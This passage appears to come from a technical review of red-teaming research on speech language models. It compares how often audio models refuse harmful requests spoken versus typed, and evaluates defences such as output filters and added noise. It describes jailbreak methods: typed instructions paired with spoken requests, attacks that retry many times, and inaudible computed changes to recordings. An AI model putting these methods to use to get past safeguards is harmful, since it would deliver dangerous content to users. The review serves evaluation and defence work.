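OpenAI acknowledges several limits of the method. It left out or rewrote prompts that don't work aloud, such as equations and code, and some of the remaining errors may come from the text-to-speech software rather than the model. Synthetic speech may also differ from what users send, such as in intonation, background noise or people talking over each other. OpenAI partly checked this with 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries and found no difference in safety behaviour between voices. But it saw anecdotal evidence that poor recordings, noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety, which a test on clean recordings would miss.

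The public voice mode had a safeguard in addition to GPT-4o's own refusals. OpenAI ran a moderation model over transcripts of what the user and GPT-4o said, and blocked the output if that model detected harmful language.

### Two systems with the same parts

In October, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *VoiceBench*, put the 520 AdvBench requests to seven open speech language models, an audio version of GPT-4o and two cascades. They had GPT-4o rewrite anything hard to pronounce, used Google's text-to-speech software, and checked the recordings by hand. The recordings last about five seconds on average, and the models received them without any typed instruction. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase. These are the refusal rates, in percent:

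| System | Speech recogniser or encoder | Text model | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama cascade | Whisper large | Llama 3.1 8B | 96.5 | 98.1 |
| GPT-4o cascade | Whisper large | GPT-4o | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | not public | not public | – | 98.7 |
| DiVA | Whisper large | Llama 3 8B | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper large | Qwen 7B | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Mini-Omni2 | Whisper small | Qwen2 0.5B | 92.9 | 57.5 |
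| Moshi | Mimi | Helium | – | 44.2 |
| Mini-Omni | Whisper small | Qwen2 0.5B | 86.3 | 37.1 |
| VITA | its own | Mixtral 8x7B | 95.2 | 26.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Whisper large | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.5 | 11.3 |

The most useful comparison is between the Llama cascade and LLaMA-Omni, because they contain the same versions of Whisper and Llama. The cascade declined 510 of the 520 spoken requests, so the recordings were clear enough and the text model had learned to refuse what was in them. LLaMA-Omni declined 59 of the spoken requests but 512 of the typed ones, so its extra training hadn't erased those refusals. Perhaps the audio vectors fell outside the range of inputs covered by the backbone's safety training, or perhaps training on spoken instructions taught the model to answer any spoken request. VoiceBench can't separate these explanations.

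DiVA declined 98% of the harmful requests and LLaMA-Omni 11%. Misunderstood speech is unlikely to be the main reason for LLaMA-Omni's low rate, because the two models apparently handle speech about equally well. On a set of 636 harmless, open-ended spoken questions, a model judge gave LLaMA-Omni an average of 3.70 out of 5 and DiVA 3.67. DiVA may have learned to refuse through distillation, the method its developers used to train it, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of another.

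DiVA's results also suggest that safety is not simply a by-product of general ability. Its overall score on VoiceBench, which also covers knowledge and instruction-following, fell from 81 with typed input to 56 with spoken input, while its refusal rate fell by one percentage point.

The low refusal rates of the smallest models are harder to interpret. Mini-Omni averaged only 1.95 out of 5 on the harmless spoken questions, so many of its answers to harmful ones may be useless rather than dangerous.

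The Llama cascade declined eight more requests in speech than in text, a difference small enough to come from randomness in the model's answers or from slight changes in wording when the requests were converted to speech and transcribed back. The GPT-4o cascade declined 511 spoken requests and GPT-4o-Audio declined 513, so giving GPT-4o the audio directly did not visibly reduce its refusals. This independently supports OpenAI's claim, though AdvBench is an easy test. Five systems scored between 96% and 99% on it, too close together to show which is safest.

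Chen and colleagues also varied accents, speaking speed, noise and echoes, but only with harmless questions, so VoiceBench doesn't show whether the models that refused harmful requests in a clean Google voice would also refuse them from a person on a bad phone line.

Other researchers and developers later ran similar tests. Microsoft compared typed and spoken harmful prompts for Phi-4-Multimodal, and Lin and colleagues used spoken AdvBench to test their defence. *VocalBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included 400 spoken safety items in a benchmark of 9,400. The items came from the test portion of a different dataset, SafetyTraining, and included requests about violence, illegal acts and discrimination. VoiceBench relied on checks by hand, whereas Liu and colleagues first transcribed each recording with Whisper. They kept it if the transcript was right or differed only in words that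 sound the same, and otherwise synthesised it again until it passed a manual check. They also used a range of voices. They too measured the refusal rate, which is enough to rank speech models on spoken requests, but measuring how much of a model's weakness comes from speech would also require a typed run.

### Counting attempts or counting questions

The Monash study, *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, used 350 questions in seven harmful categories from Figstep. It tested Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio from Alibaba, two sizes of an open model named SALMONN, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team asked each question five times, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers. It then calculated two attack success rates. The per-attempt rate is the share of all 1,750 answers that were harmful. The per-question rate is the share of the 350 questions that got at least one harmful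 answer in five attempts. If question $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of a harmful answer each time, and the attempts are independent, the expected rates over $n$ questions are

$$R_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad R_{\text{question}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[1-(1-p_i)^5\big]$$

Suppose someone asks ten forbidden questions about conjuring five times each, and 10 of the 50 answers give away a secret. The per-attempt rate is 20%. The per-question rate, which is the share of questions that produced at least one such answer, is also 20% if two questions produced all ten, but 100% if every question produced one. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, we would expect a per-question rate of $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%. The per-question rate can never be lower than the per-attempt rate, and how much higher it is depends on how concentrated the harmful answers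 are in a few questions.

These are the results for the study's three conditions, in percent. The instruction, always typed, asks for detailed steps:

| Model | Typed alone, per question | Typed with instruction, per question | Spoken with instruction, per question | Spoken with instruction, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.71 | 44.00 | 77.24 | 56.65 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 20.95 | 28.48 | 56.67 | 28.11 |
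| SALMONN-7B | 32.76 | 63.90 | 67.33 | 52.06 |
| SALMONN-13B | 45.43 | 70.29 | 75.33 | 68.76 |
| Average of these four | 29.71 | 51.67 | 69.14 | 51.40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.00 | 0.38 | 1.81 | 0.44 |

The study's headline figure of 69.14% is the average per-question rate for the four open models. The average per-attempt rate is about 51%. For Qwen2-Audio, the rate is 28.11% per attempt and 57% per question. If every question had had the same 28.11% chance on each attempt, about 81% would have got through at least once in five attempts, so some questions were evidently much easier to get past the model than others. Questions that got through at least once did so in about two and a half of the five attempts on average, so the model often refused a question on some attempts and answered it on others.

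### The typed instruction matters as much as the voice

For the four open models, the average per-question rate was 39 percentage points higher with spoken questions than with plain typed ones. Adding the typed instruction, before any audio was used, accounted for 22 of those points. For SALMONN-7B, the instruction added 31 points and speech only 3, while for Qwen2-Audio the instruction added about 8 points and speech 28.

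The team also played the questions to Qwen2-Audio with no typed text. The per-question rate was then 25.43%, less than half the rate with the instruction. Compared with plain typed questions, speech alone added 4.5 points and the instruction alone added 7.5, but the two together added almost 36. A result for "spoken requests" can therefore depend heavily on what is typed next to them. The model may treat the harmless typed line as the user's request and the recording as material to work on, but the study doesn't test this.

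As a baseline, the study put the typed questions to the speech models' text backbones. For both Qwen models it used Qwen-7B-Chat, which gave at least one harmful answer to 8.10% of the plain questions and 21.81% of those with the instruction. The speech models' rates on spoken questions averaged 45 points above the second figure, which the study attributes to audio training diluting the backbone's safety. Part of the increase already appears with typed input, especially for Qwen-Audio, whose rate was 44.00%. However, Chen and colleagues list Qwen2-Audio's text model as Qwen-7B, without "Chat". If Alibaba started from a version without chat training, the study compared two models that learned to refuse separately, and the difference between them isn't a loss of safety from audio training.

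Another problem is that the 69.14% average combines two models with real refusals and two versions of SALMONN, which never had many. This makes it a poor estimate of what speech does to safety training. SALMONN's backbones are versions of Vicuna, a text model without safety training, and with the instruction they gave harmful answers to 81% and 76% of the typed questions. SALMONN scored somewhat lower than Vicuna, which the study attributes to irrelevant answers. SALMONN-7B tended to open its harmful and safe answers with the same words, such as "Sure", whereas most of Qwen2-Audio's safe answers were explicit refusals. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* similarly attributes SALMONN-13B's higher rates to a more capable model that strays off the question less.

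Gemini 1.5 Pro was far safer on these plain questions, giving harmful answers in 0.44% of attempts even when the questions were spoken. The study suggests this is because Google trained Gemini on several kinds of input from the start and runs a separate safety filter, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributes. The same model gave at least one harmful answer to 70.67% of 50 questions adapted from AdvBench when the request was disguised in a way designed around the audio channel.

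### Noise and silence

The study also tested audio that contained no request. The team typed the plain harmful questions and attached 2 to 14 seconds of silence or random noise. Since the words were the same and were given as text, mishearing couldn't affect the result.

Qwen-Audio's per-question rate still changed by up to 32.58 percentage points, from a baseline of 19.71%. This is the largest change across several kinds and lengths of sound, so a typical one would be smaller. Random noise affected all four open models. Silence affected the two Qwen models but made little difference to SALMONN. Some of the harm that researchers attribute to spoken requests may therefore come from the presence of any audio, even without speech. A good control would be a typed request with a silent recording attached, but neither VoiceBench nor the GPT-4o card reports one.

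To look for a cause, the team plotted the models' internal vectors for harmful questions and for harmless counterparts, such as how to prevent a crime rather than commit it. In Qwen-Audio, the vectors for the two kinds of question formed separate groups when the questions were typed but mixed together when they were spoken. In Qwen2-Audio, they stayed separate in speech, but the gap was narrower. Adding noise to a typed question moved its vector far from its original position. These results fit the idea that the backbone's boundary between refusing and answering doesn't extend well to audio. I'd treat this as a hypothesis, because the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which can distort distances, and nobody tested whether changing the vectors changed the answers.

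### Why the three results differ

The three tests differ in nearly every choice a tester can make:

| | GPT-4o card | VoiceBench | *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o | Seven open models, GPT-4o-Audio, two cascades | Four open models, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Prompts | OpenAI's own safety tests | 520 from AdvBench | 350 from Figstep |
| Typed instruction with the audio | None mentioned | None | Asks for detailed steps |
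| Attempts per prompt | Not stated | One | Five |
| Scoring | Rule-based classifier | Refusal phrases | Model judge |

Qwen2-Audio appears in two of them, which lets us follow the gap from one to the other:

| Spoken test of Qwen2-Audio | Result |
|---|---|
| Figstep with typed instruction, per question | 56.67% harmful |
| The same, per attempt | 28.11% harmful |
| Figstep without typed instruction, per attempt | 10.06% harmful |
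| AdvBench without typed instruction, one attempt | 3.27% not refused |

Counting single attempts halves the rate, and removing the instruction cuts the remaining rate by almost two thirds. The last step changes both the prompts and the scoring, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Lin and colleagues found a large gap between the two sets with the same judge and instruction, which suggests that the prompts matter. But their Figstep figure for one attempt, 51.6%, is nearly twice the 28.11% here, so the judge or the selection of questions probably matters too. The Monash team acknowledges that its judge produces some false alarms, which would make its rates slightly too high.

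Speech does not measurably weaken Qwen2-Audio's refusals on AdvBench. On Figstep, it raises the attack success rate by a few percentage points if the user only speaks, and by 28 points if a typed instruction comes with the recording. Anyone who quotes one of these results should therefore name the benchmark and say whether the request included typed text.

OpenAI's result also differs because the company tested a single model, which it had trained for voice use, on kinds of content the model had already learned to refuse. Those conditions were favourable, although VoiceBench's figure for GPT-4o-Audio is consistent with OpenAI's result. Several 2024 systems therefore already showed the similarity between written and spoken refusals that the VoxSafeBench benchmark reported in 2026.

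LLaMA-Omni refused 512 requests when they were written but only 59 when they were spoken. The way refusals were counted can't explain the drop, since the prompts were easy, no typed instruction was added, and written and spoken requests were scored the same way. DiVA, which is built on the same encoder and a similar Llama model, refused only five fewer requests when they were spoken.

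## JALMBench: which model designs carry text safety over to audio

DiVA reliably refuses spoken requests and LLaMA-Omni doesn't, and something other than the choice of encoder must explain the difference. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares both with ten other models. It concludes that text safety partly carries over to audio, and more so in models trained on interleaved sequences, which mix text and audio. The evidence for partial carryover is decent, but the evidence that interleaved training improves it rests largely on one model.

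JALMBench appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It contains 11,316 text samples and 245,355 audio samples, totalling more than 1,000 hours of audio, and covers 12 models, eight attack methods and five defences. It has far fewer distinct requests than samples. In the first version, which Peng, Liu and colleagues released in May 2025, all 51,381 recordings derived from 50 AdvBench requests. The rates in this section for individual models, attacks and defences are from that version. Each request accounts for two percentage points of a rate, so small differences mean little, and individual rates can differ considerably in the larger edition.

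### Plain requests

Peng and colleagues had Google's text-to-speech software read the 50 requests in a neutral American voice. GPT-4o then scored each model's written answer from 1 (safest) to 5 (least safe), and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. These are the attack success rates for the plain requests, in percent:

| Model | How audio enters the backbone | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
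| SpeechGPT | Discrete tokens | 24 | 6 |
| Spirit LM | Discrete tokens | 68 | 30 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete tokens | 10 | 12 |
| SALMONN | Continuous vectors | 38 | 32 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous vectors | 0 | 4 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous vectors | 2 | 66 |
| DiVA | Continuous vectors | 4 | 4 |
| Freeze-Omni | Continuous vectors | 6 | 0 |
| VITA-1.0 | Continuous vectors | 12 | 42 |
| VITA-1.5 | Continuous vectors | 4 | 0 |
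| GPT-4o-Audio | Not public | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not public | 2 | 0 |
| Average | | 14.2 | 16.3 |

Hardly any model matches the averages, which suggest that speech makes models slightly less safe. LLaMA-Omni went from one harmful answer for typed requests to 33 in speech, and VITA-1.0 went from six to 21. The other ten models gave fewer harmful answers in speech, 8.8% on average against 15.6% for typed requests.

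Part of that fall comes from models that handle audio badly. Peng and colleagues explain the results for Spirit LM and SpeechGPT, whose rates fell the most, this way. They also note that SALMONN and Gemini sometimes agree to help but provide nothing further, so a judge has little reason to call the response harmful. A follow-up question might have drawn out more, but the benchmark doesn't include multi-turn conversations.

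The best evidence that refusals carry over comes from six models with rates of 6% or less in both conditions: Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, Freeze-Omni, VITA-1.5, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini. Transfer is "partial" mainly because it works in some models and fails badly in others.

"Transfer" may be the wrong word even for these six. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes JALMBench as a test of whether text-only alignment carries over to spoken requests. That description fits only models that had no safety training on speech, and Microsoft gave Phi-4-Multimodal such training.

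The results for LLaMA-Omni and DiVA agree with those from VoiceBench. LLaMA-Omni declined 11% of the spoken requests in VoiceBench and gave harmful answers to 66% in JALMBench. If the two sets of requests are comparable, nearly a quarter of its responses were neither refusals nor clearly harmful.

### Attacks carried over from text and attacks specific to audio

Four of the eight attacks come from research on text models. They reword a request or surround it with other text, and Peng and colleagues tested the result both typed and read aloud. The other four are specific to audio and use either a recording or a recording combined with typed text.

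Attacks carried over from text succeeded less often in speech, at 37.5% on average against 49.7% when typed, partly because the recordings are long. Recordings of one attack average 330 seconds, which Peng and colleagues say is longer than the models can process. The success rate against LLaMA-Omni fell from 66% for plain spoken requests to 2% for this attack and for another whose recordings average 75 seconds. The rate presumably fell because the model lost track of the request, not because it became safer.

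The attacks specific to audio succeeded 72.9% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the other two, because the attacks get different numbers of attempts and Peng and colleagues count an attack as successful on a request if any attempt works. One carried-over attack gets 40 attempts at each request, and two of the audio attacks get 30 and 600. These three attacks had average success rates between 89% and 97% in speech, and no other attack exceeded 53%.

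The models differ greatly on plain requests but very little under the most effective attack. GPT-4o-Audio gave no harmful answers to plain spoken requests, but this attack succeeded on all 50. It succeeded 98% of the time on both Qwen2-Audio and GLM-4-Voice. A model design that carries text refusals over to speech can therefore handle plain requests safely and still fail under attack.

Peng and colleagues also measured how long attacks took. Attacks that succeeded more than 60% of the time typically needed at least 100 seconds per request. The paper describes this as impractical in the real world, but that is hard to accept because a determined person would wait two minutes.

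### How interleaving might carry refusals over

For the coin question, an interleaved training sequence might give "How does the" as text tokens, "vanishing coin trick" as audio tokens and "work?" as text tokens. The model learns to predict each token from everything before it. Information about what the speaker said helps it predict the text after the audio, so training pushes it to represent spoken words much as it represents written ones. If it later receives the whole question as audio, its internal state should resemble the one that the typed question produces, and the refusal it learned from text should follow.

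Discrete tokens may make it easier to carry text safety over to audio. GLM-4-Voice turns every 0.08 seconds of sound into one token, so our two-second question becomes 25 entries from a fixed list, and the model can learn a meaning for each entry just as it does for words. By contrast, Peng and colleagues think models that take continuous vectors can't directly use the backbone's safety and need safety training on audio. They hypothesize that models inherit text safety through interleaving.

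As evidence, JALMBench reports that GLM-4-Voice is about equally safe in both channels, with rates of 10% and 12%. It also plots the internal states of three models. In GLM-4-Voice, typed and spoken requests lie close together. In LLaMA-Omni, harmful and harmless spoken requests form a single cluster, while typed ones form separate clusters. Qwen2-Audio separates harmful from harmless speech more clearly than LLaMA-Omni, even though both use the same audio encoder.

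That last comparison, like the one between LLaMA-Omni and DiVA, shows that the encoder alone doesn't determine the outcome. But these plots, like the Monash team's, can't establish that closeness between text and audio causes refusals.

### Does the comparison isolate the design?

JALMBench's results don't establish that discrete tokens and interleaved training carry text safety over to audio. Only three of the models take discrete tokens, and two of them behave quite unlike GLM-4-Voice. *OpenS2S* (2025), a paper on another speech model, lists Spirit LM alongside GLM-4-Voice as a model with interleaved training, yet Spirit LM gave harmful answers to 68% of typed requests and 30% of spoken ones. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a model can't carry over refusals that it mostly lacks in text. But it leaves GLM-4-Voice as the only open model whose results clearly support it.

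We can get a broader measure by including the four carried-over attacks, which also exist in typed and spoken form. For each model, take the difference between the typed and spoken rates in each of the five conditions, ignore its direction, and average:

| Model | How audio enters the backbone | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | Not public | 4.8 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete tokens | 6.4 |
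| VITA-1.5 | Continuous vectors | 6.4 |
| DiVA | Continuous vectors | 7.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous vectors | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not public | 14.4 |
| Freeze-Omni | Continuous vectors | 16.4 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous vectors | 24.8 |
| VITA-1.0 | Continuous vectors | 31.2 |
| SALMONN | Continuous vectors | 31.6 |
| SpeechGPT | Discrete tokens | 37.2 |
| Spirit LM | Discrete tokens | 38.0 |

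GLM-4-Voice, which uses discrete tokens, has a small gap between text and audio safety, but VITA-1.5 has an equally small gap with continuous vectors, and DiVA's is only slightly larger. The other two models with discrete tokens have the largest gaps, probably in part because they understand speech poorly. A model with a small gap can still be unsafe. Under one attack, GLM-4-Voice gave harmful answers to 76% of typed requests and 72% of spoken ones.

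The models that take continuous vectors also differ too much from one another for input type to be the main explanation. VITA-1.0 gave harmful answers to 42% of plain spoken requests and its successor to none, though both take continuous vectors. *OpenS2S* groups LLaMA-Omni with Freeze-Omni as text models connected to external speech modules, but their rates of harmful answers to spoken requests were 66% and 0%. Freeze-Omni's developers kept its backbone frozen, which may have preserved its refusals. Distillation may explain DiVA's refusals. So developers seem to have found several ways to make models refuse harmful spoken requests without interleaving, at least when the requests are plain.

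*GLM-4-Voice* (2024), the model's technical report, describes pre-training on a trillion tokens of speech and text data and a supervised speech tokenizer. The model's small gap could come from interleaving, discrete tokens, the tokenizer's training, the amount of data, the backbone or safety training. JALMBench compares finished models, in which all of these vary at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

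The order of training could also matter. If developers interleave text and audio before teaching refusals, the model can learn to refuse using a representation shared by both. Training a model that already refuses on a huge amount of new data might weaken its refusals.

The result for GLM-4-Voice is also imprecise, because its rates of 10% and 12% represent only five and six harmful answers out of 50. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for six out of 50 is about 6% to 24%.

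A proper test of interleaving would build four models from one backbone, using either discrete tokens or continuous vectors, each with and without interleaved training. All four would get the same amount of speech data and the same safety training, and researchers would check that they understood the requests equally well. If the two interleaved models then refused more spoken requests than the other two, the difference could be attributed to interleaving. Interleaving is promising, but until someone runs such a test, developers shouldn't rely on it in place of testing spoken refusals directly.

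### Topics

Peng and colleagues sorted the requests into seven topics. The table gives average attack success rates across the 12 models, in percent:

| Topic | Plain spoken requests | Plain requests and all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 22 | 56 |
| Cybersecurity | 19 | 53 |
| Fraud | 19 | 53 |
| Sabotage | 17 | 52 |
| Abuse | 13 | 49 |
| Illegal acts | 14 | 46 |
| Violence | 7 | 44 |

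For plain requests, the rate for misinformation is three times the rate for violence. The ratio is much smaller in the second column because several attacks succeed almost every time on every topic.

Peng and colleagues conclude that models are good at detecting openly violent requests and weaker on less explicit harm. A request for a hateful political speech succeeded 18% of the time, against 67% for a fake news story meant to cause panic. Their explanation is reasonable, but the models' ability may also affect the results. Any fluent model can write a convincing fake news story, but harmful answers on some other topics require technical knowledge that a small model may not have. With only 50 requests across seven topics, one or two unusual requests could also change the ranking of topics.

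### Voices, accents and languages

Another 700 recordings repeat the plain requests in male and female American voices, three other English accents and nine other languages. The average attack success rate was 16.3% with the neutral American voice and 18.8% with either the male or the female one. It was 16.8% with a British accent, 19.7% with an Indian accent and 20.5% with an Australian accent.

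There is reason to doubt both of Peng and colleagues' conclusions, that gender has little effect and that non-American accents tend to raise the rate of harmful answers. Out of 600 answers, the Australian accent produced 25 more harmful ones than the neutral American voice, and 12 of those came from Spirit LM and VITA-1.0, which were already among the least safe models. Compared with the male or female American voice, the Australian accent raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

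The averages also hide large effects in individual models. VITA-1.0 gave harmful answers to 60% of requests in the female voice and 36% in the male voice. An Indian accent raised GLM-4-Voice's rate of harmful answers from 12% to 26%. If interleaving gives spoken words nearly the same representation as written ones, as the hypothesis requires, it evidently does so less well for some accents.

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a study with a clearer effect, Multi-AudioJail, in which varying emotion, speaker traits or accent changed which requests models refused. JALMBench's voice test doesn't vary emotion, and all its voices come from one company's software. Peng and colleagues suggest adding human recordings and a wider range of accents and emotions.

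In the nine other languages, average rates fell to between 4.3% for Japanese and 10.8% for Chinese. Peng and colleagues suggest that many models simply understand these languages poorly when spoken. The fall comes mostly from models that did badly in English. Several models that did well in English got worse:

- Qwen2-Audio rose from 4% in English to 18% in Portuguese and 16% in Russian.
- VITA-1.5 rose from 0% to 20% in Spanish and 18% in Chinese.
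- Gemini rose from 0% to 12% in Chinese and 10% in Arabic.

For these models, an English test overstates how safe they are for everyone else.

### Defences

Peng and colleagues tried five defences, none of them made for audio. Three are written instructions that tell the model to reject malicious requests. These are AdaShield and two named after the projects they come from, FigStep and JailbreakBench, and all three began as defences for models that take images. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, are filters that check the model's answer and block it if it breaks a safety policy.

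The table gives average attack success rates, in percent, for spoken prompts. "One attempt" averages four attacks that try each request once, and "many attempts" averages the three that try it 30, 40 or 600 times. The overall figure also includes plain requests and an attack that uses 18 altered versions of each recording.

| Defence | Plain requests | One attempt | Many attempts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
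| None | 16.3 | 27 | 93 | 50.7 |
| JailbreakBench instruction | 8.2 | 23 | 89 | 45.3 |
| FigStep instruction | 6.3 | 22 | 81 | 41.9 |
| AdaShield instruction | 4.5 | 14 | 64 | 31.0 |
| Azure filter | 11.8 | 19 | 89 | 44.1 |
| Llama Guard filter | 0.2 | 6 | 84 | 34.5 |

AdaShield lowered the overall rate the most, by 19.7 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy by about 6.3 points on 455 spoken multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. Peng and colleagues think accuracy fell because the models prioritised the defence instruction over the question. Llama Guard lowered the overall rate by 16.2 points and accuracy by only 0.1 points.

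That small loss makes the filter look slightly better than it is. Answers to general-knowledge questions almost never look harmful, so the test gives a filter few chances to make a mistake. Harmless questions that sound alarming, like those in XSTest, would be a harder test.

Peng and colleagues conclude that general moderation tools improve security only slightly and that speech models need their own defences. The improvement is slight on average, but it varies widely. Llama Guard, for example, cut harmful answers to plain spoken requests from 98 out of 600 to one. For a model like LLaMA-Omni, whose main failing is that it answers harmful requests when they are spoken, an ordinary text filter on the output seems to fix most of the problem.

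The Llama Guard filter does poorly against attacks that make many attempts. If an attempt has a 20% chance of producing a harmful answer and the filter catches four out of five such answers, the chance per attempt falls to 4%. But over 40 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is still $1-0.96^{40}$, or about 80%. The filter mostly delays the attacker. With it in place, the 600-attempt attack needed 117 tries on average instead of 37, and the 40-attempt attack needed 19 instead of 11. A provider could use that delay to limit repeated attempts or suspend suspicious accounts, but JALMBench doesn't test such measures.

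Azure's standard categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which leave out much of the fraud and hacking in AdvBench. This probably also helps explain why Azure blocked so few of the harmful answers, even to plain requests.

Defences designed for audio may well help against altered recordings. They would do less against the 40-attempt attack, which rewords the request. That attack succeeded 95% of the time when typed and 93% when spoken, and Llama Guard lowered the spoken figure only to 90%. The weakness is in how the backbone handles language, so a better audio defence would not fix it.

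## Safety training on speech and defences against altered recordings

JALMBench tested only defences that came from work on text and images. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues at Amazon (2024) had already tried one made for sound. They first trained speech models on speech to refuse harmful requests, and found that this training worked well on ordinary recordings but failed almost completely on slightly altered ones.

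### Teaching refusals with synthetic speech

The team built its models on two backbones, Flan-T5-XL and Mistral-7B, neither of which had explicit safety training. When given the harmful test questions as text, Mistral answered 3.9% of them safely and Flan-T5 2.2%. The speech models could therefore inherit almost no refusal behaviour from the backbones and had to learn it from the new training.

The researchers used text-to-speech software to turn 160,000 written instructions into about 150 hours of audio, and paired each instruction with a written answer. Some instructions came from Alpaca, a general instruction set, and others from the safety portion of another set, Moss. They froze the encoder and backbone and trained only the layers connecting the two, plus a small set of LoRA weights. For Mistral, this came to 66 million parameters in total. Most of the models had first been trained to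 transcribe speech on 2,500 hours of recordings.

For the test, Peri and colleagues started from 390 harmful questions and kept the 180 that two leading text models both declined. Fifteen American speakers read these aloud, and the team used each reading at two sampling rates, which made 360 recordings. Another 100 questions were harmless and synthetic. A model judge, Claude 2.1, labelled answers to the harmful questions as safe or unsafe and as relevant or irrelevant, and answers to the harmless ones as helpful or not. These are the main results, in percent:

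| Model | Input | Safe | Safe and relevant | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Text | 75.0 | 73.9 | 88 |
| Mistral, tuned on the same data in writing | Text | 63.9 | 63.9 | 88 |
| SpeechGPT | Text | 53.3 | 53.3 | 92 |
| SpeechGPT | Speech | 61.3 | 43.9 | 63 |
| Flan-T5 speech model | Speech | 97.5 | 97.5 | 42 |
| Mistral speech model | Speech | 81.4 | 81.1 | 79 |
| The same, after written safety tuning | Speech | 84.2 | 83.9 | 81 |

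SpeechGPT's results show why relevance matters. Its safety rate is eight points higher in speech than in text, but its share of answers that are both safe and relevant is nine points lower. It often misrecognized the spoken question and gave a harmless answer about another subject.

Training on spoken examples took the Mistral model from almost no refusals to about 81% safe answers, and tuning the backbone on written safety data beforehand added only three percentage points. This is good evidence that developers can teach refusals directly through speech. The Flan-T5 model was the safest but the least helpful, mainly because its backbone is weak. Even the text version, tuned on the same data, was helpful only 53% of the time.

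Without harmless instructions in the training mix, the Mistral model with written safety tuning was safer (91.9%) but much less helpful (54%). For the version without that tuning, adding them improved both safety and helpfulness, so making a model more helpful doesn't always make it less safe.

### Changes too small to notice

The researchers then took the recordings that each model had answered safely and altered them. They measured the size of a change in decibels:

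$$\text{ratio} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{energy of the original recording}}{\text{energy of the change}}$$

A higher ratio means a quieter change. The recording has a thousand times the energy of the change at 30 decibels and a million times at 60 decibels.

Random noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels turned between 0.6% and 7.3% of the safe answers unsafe, depending on the model. Changes that an algorithm computed with full access to the model turned between 93% and 97% unsafe, at ratios of 62 to 68 decibels, which means they had less than a thousandth of the random noise's energy. These models tolerate random noise but are extremely sensitive to particular changes, which someone with the model's weights can find.

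SpeechGPT was an exception. When random noise was added to recordings it had handled safely, it gave harmful answers to 20% of them, and to 22% when the noise was fainter. Peri and colleagues tried each noisy recording three times and counted it if any answer was harmful, so some of these answers may reflect ordinary variation between runs. Playing the clean recordings three times would have been a useful control.

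Attackers without access to the weights did much worse. When the team used one model to compute changes to recordings and played the altered recordings to another, about 10% of the attacks succeeded on average, even though the team's models shared a design and training data. This is reassuring for companies that keep their weights private, but it doesn't protect open models.

In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, which other teams had trained. They tested both models on 246 AdvBench requests spoken in three synthetic voices. Neither model gave a harmful answer to the clean recordings or to recordings with random noise. Changes computed to elicit harmful answers raised attack success to 79% for Qwen2-Audio and 92% for LLaMA-Omni.

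LLaMA-Omni's attack success rate of zero is hard to believe, because the model did badly on plain spoken AdvBench requests in both VoiceBench and JALMBench. Djanibekov and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model produced a compliant response fixed in advance, so they may have missed harmful answers that were worded differently. Qwen2-Audio's zero is more credible, since other studies found rates of 3% or 4% on the same kind of request.

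Their measure can also count harmless answers as successful attacks. In one of their examples of a success, Qwen2-Audio was asked for a book that promotes illegal drugs, agreed to provide one, and then summarised *The Great Gatsby*. However, overcounting can't explain the whole effect, because the Amazon team required answers to be both unsafe and relevant and still found success rates above 90%.

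A good result on clean recordings shows how a model responds to people who simply ask, but very little about how it responds to someone who can alter the sound, so the two cases need separate tests.

### Drowning out the change

The Amazon team's own defence adds random noise to every recording before it reaches the encoder. The noise disrupts the fine waveform detail that a computed change depends on, while leaving the words intelligible.

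Without the defence, attacks succeeded 90% to 94% of the time in this experiment. Barely audible noise at 60 decibels cut that to between 3% and 8%. At 30 decibels, the success rate was no higher than 2.2% for any model.

The defence makes the models somewhat less helpful. With noise at 30 decibels, the number of helpful answers to the 100 harmless questions fell from 81 to 69 for the best Mistral model, from 79 to 71 for the other, and from 42 to 30 for Flan-T5. Peri and colleagues describe the effect as not significant, but losing about ten helpful answers in a hundred is a large drop for users, who are almost never attacking the model. Surprisingly, the much fainter noise reduced helpfulness nearly as much. With only 100 questions, each figure is uncertain by several points.

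Djanibekov and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they tried noise on Qwen2-Audio. At their lightest setting, 97.6% of answers to altered recordings were safe, but the model's word error rate rose from 2.6% to 7.3% on clear read speech and from 5.3% to 21.3% on more difficult recordings. Their heaviest noise raised the error rate on clear speech to 27.9% without making the model any safer, so even less noise than the lightest setting might have been enough.

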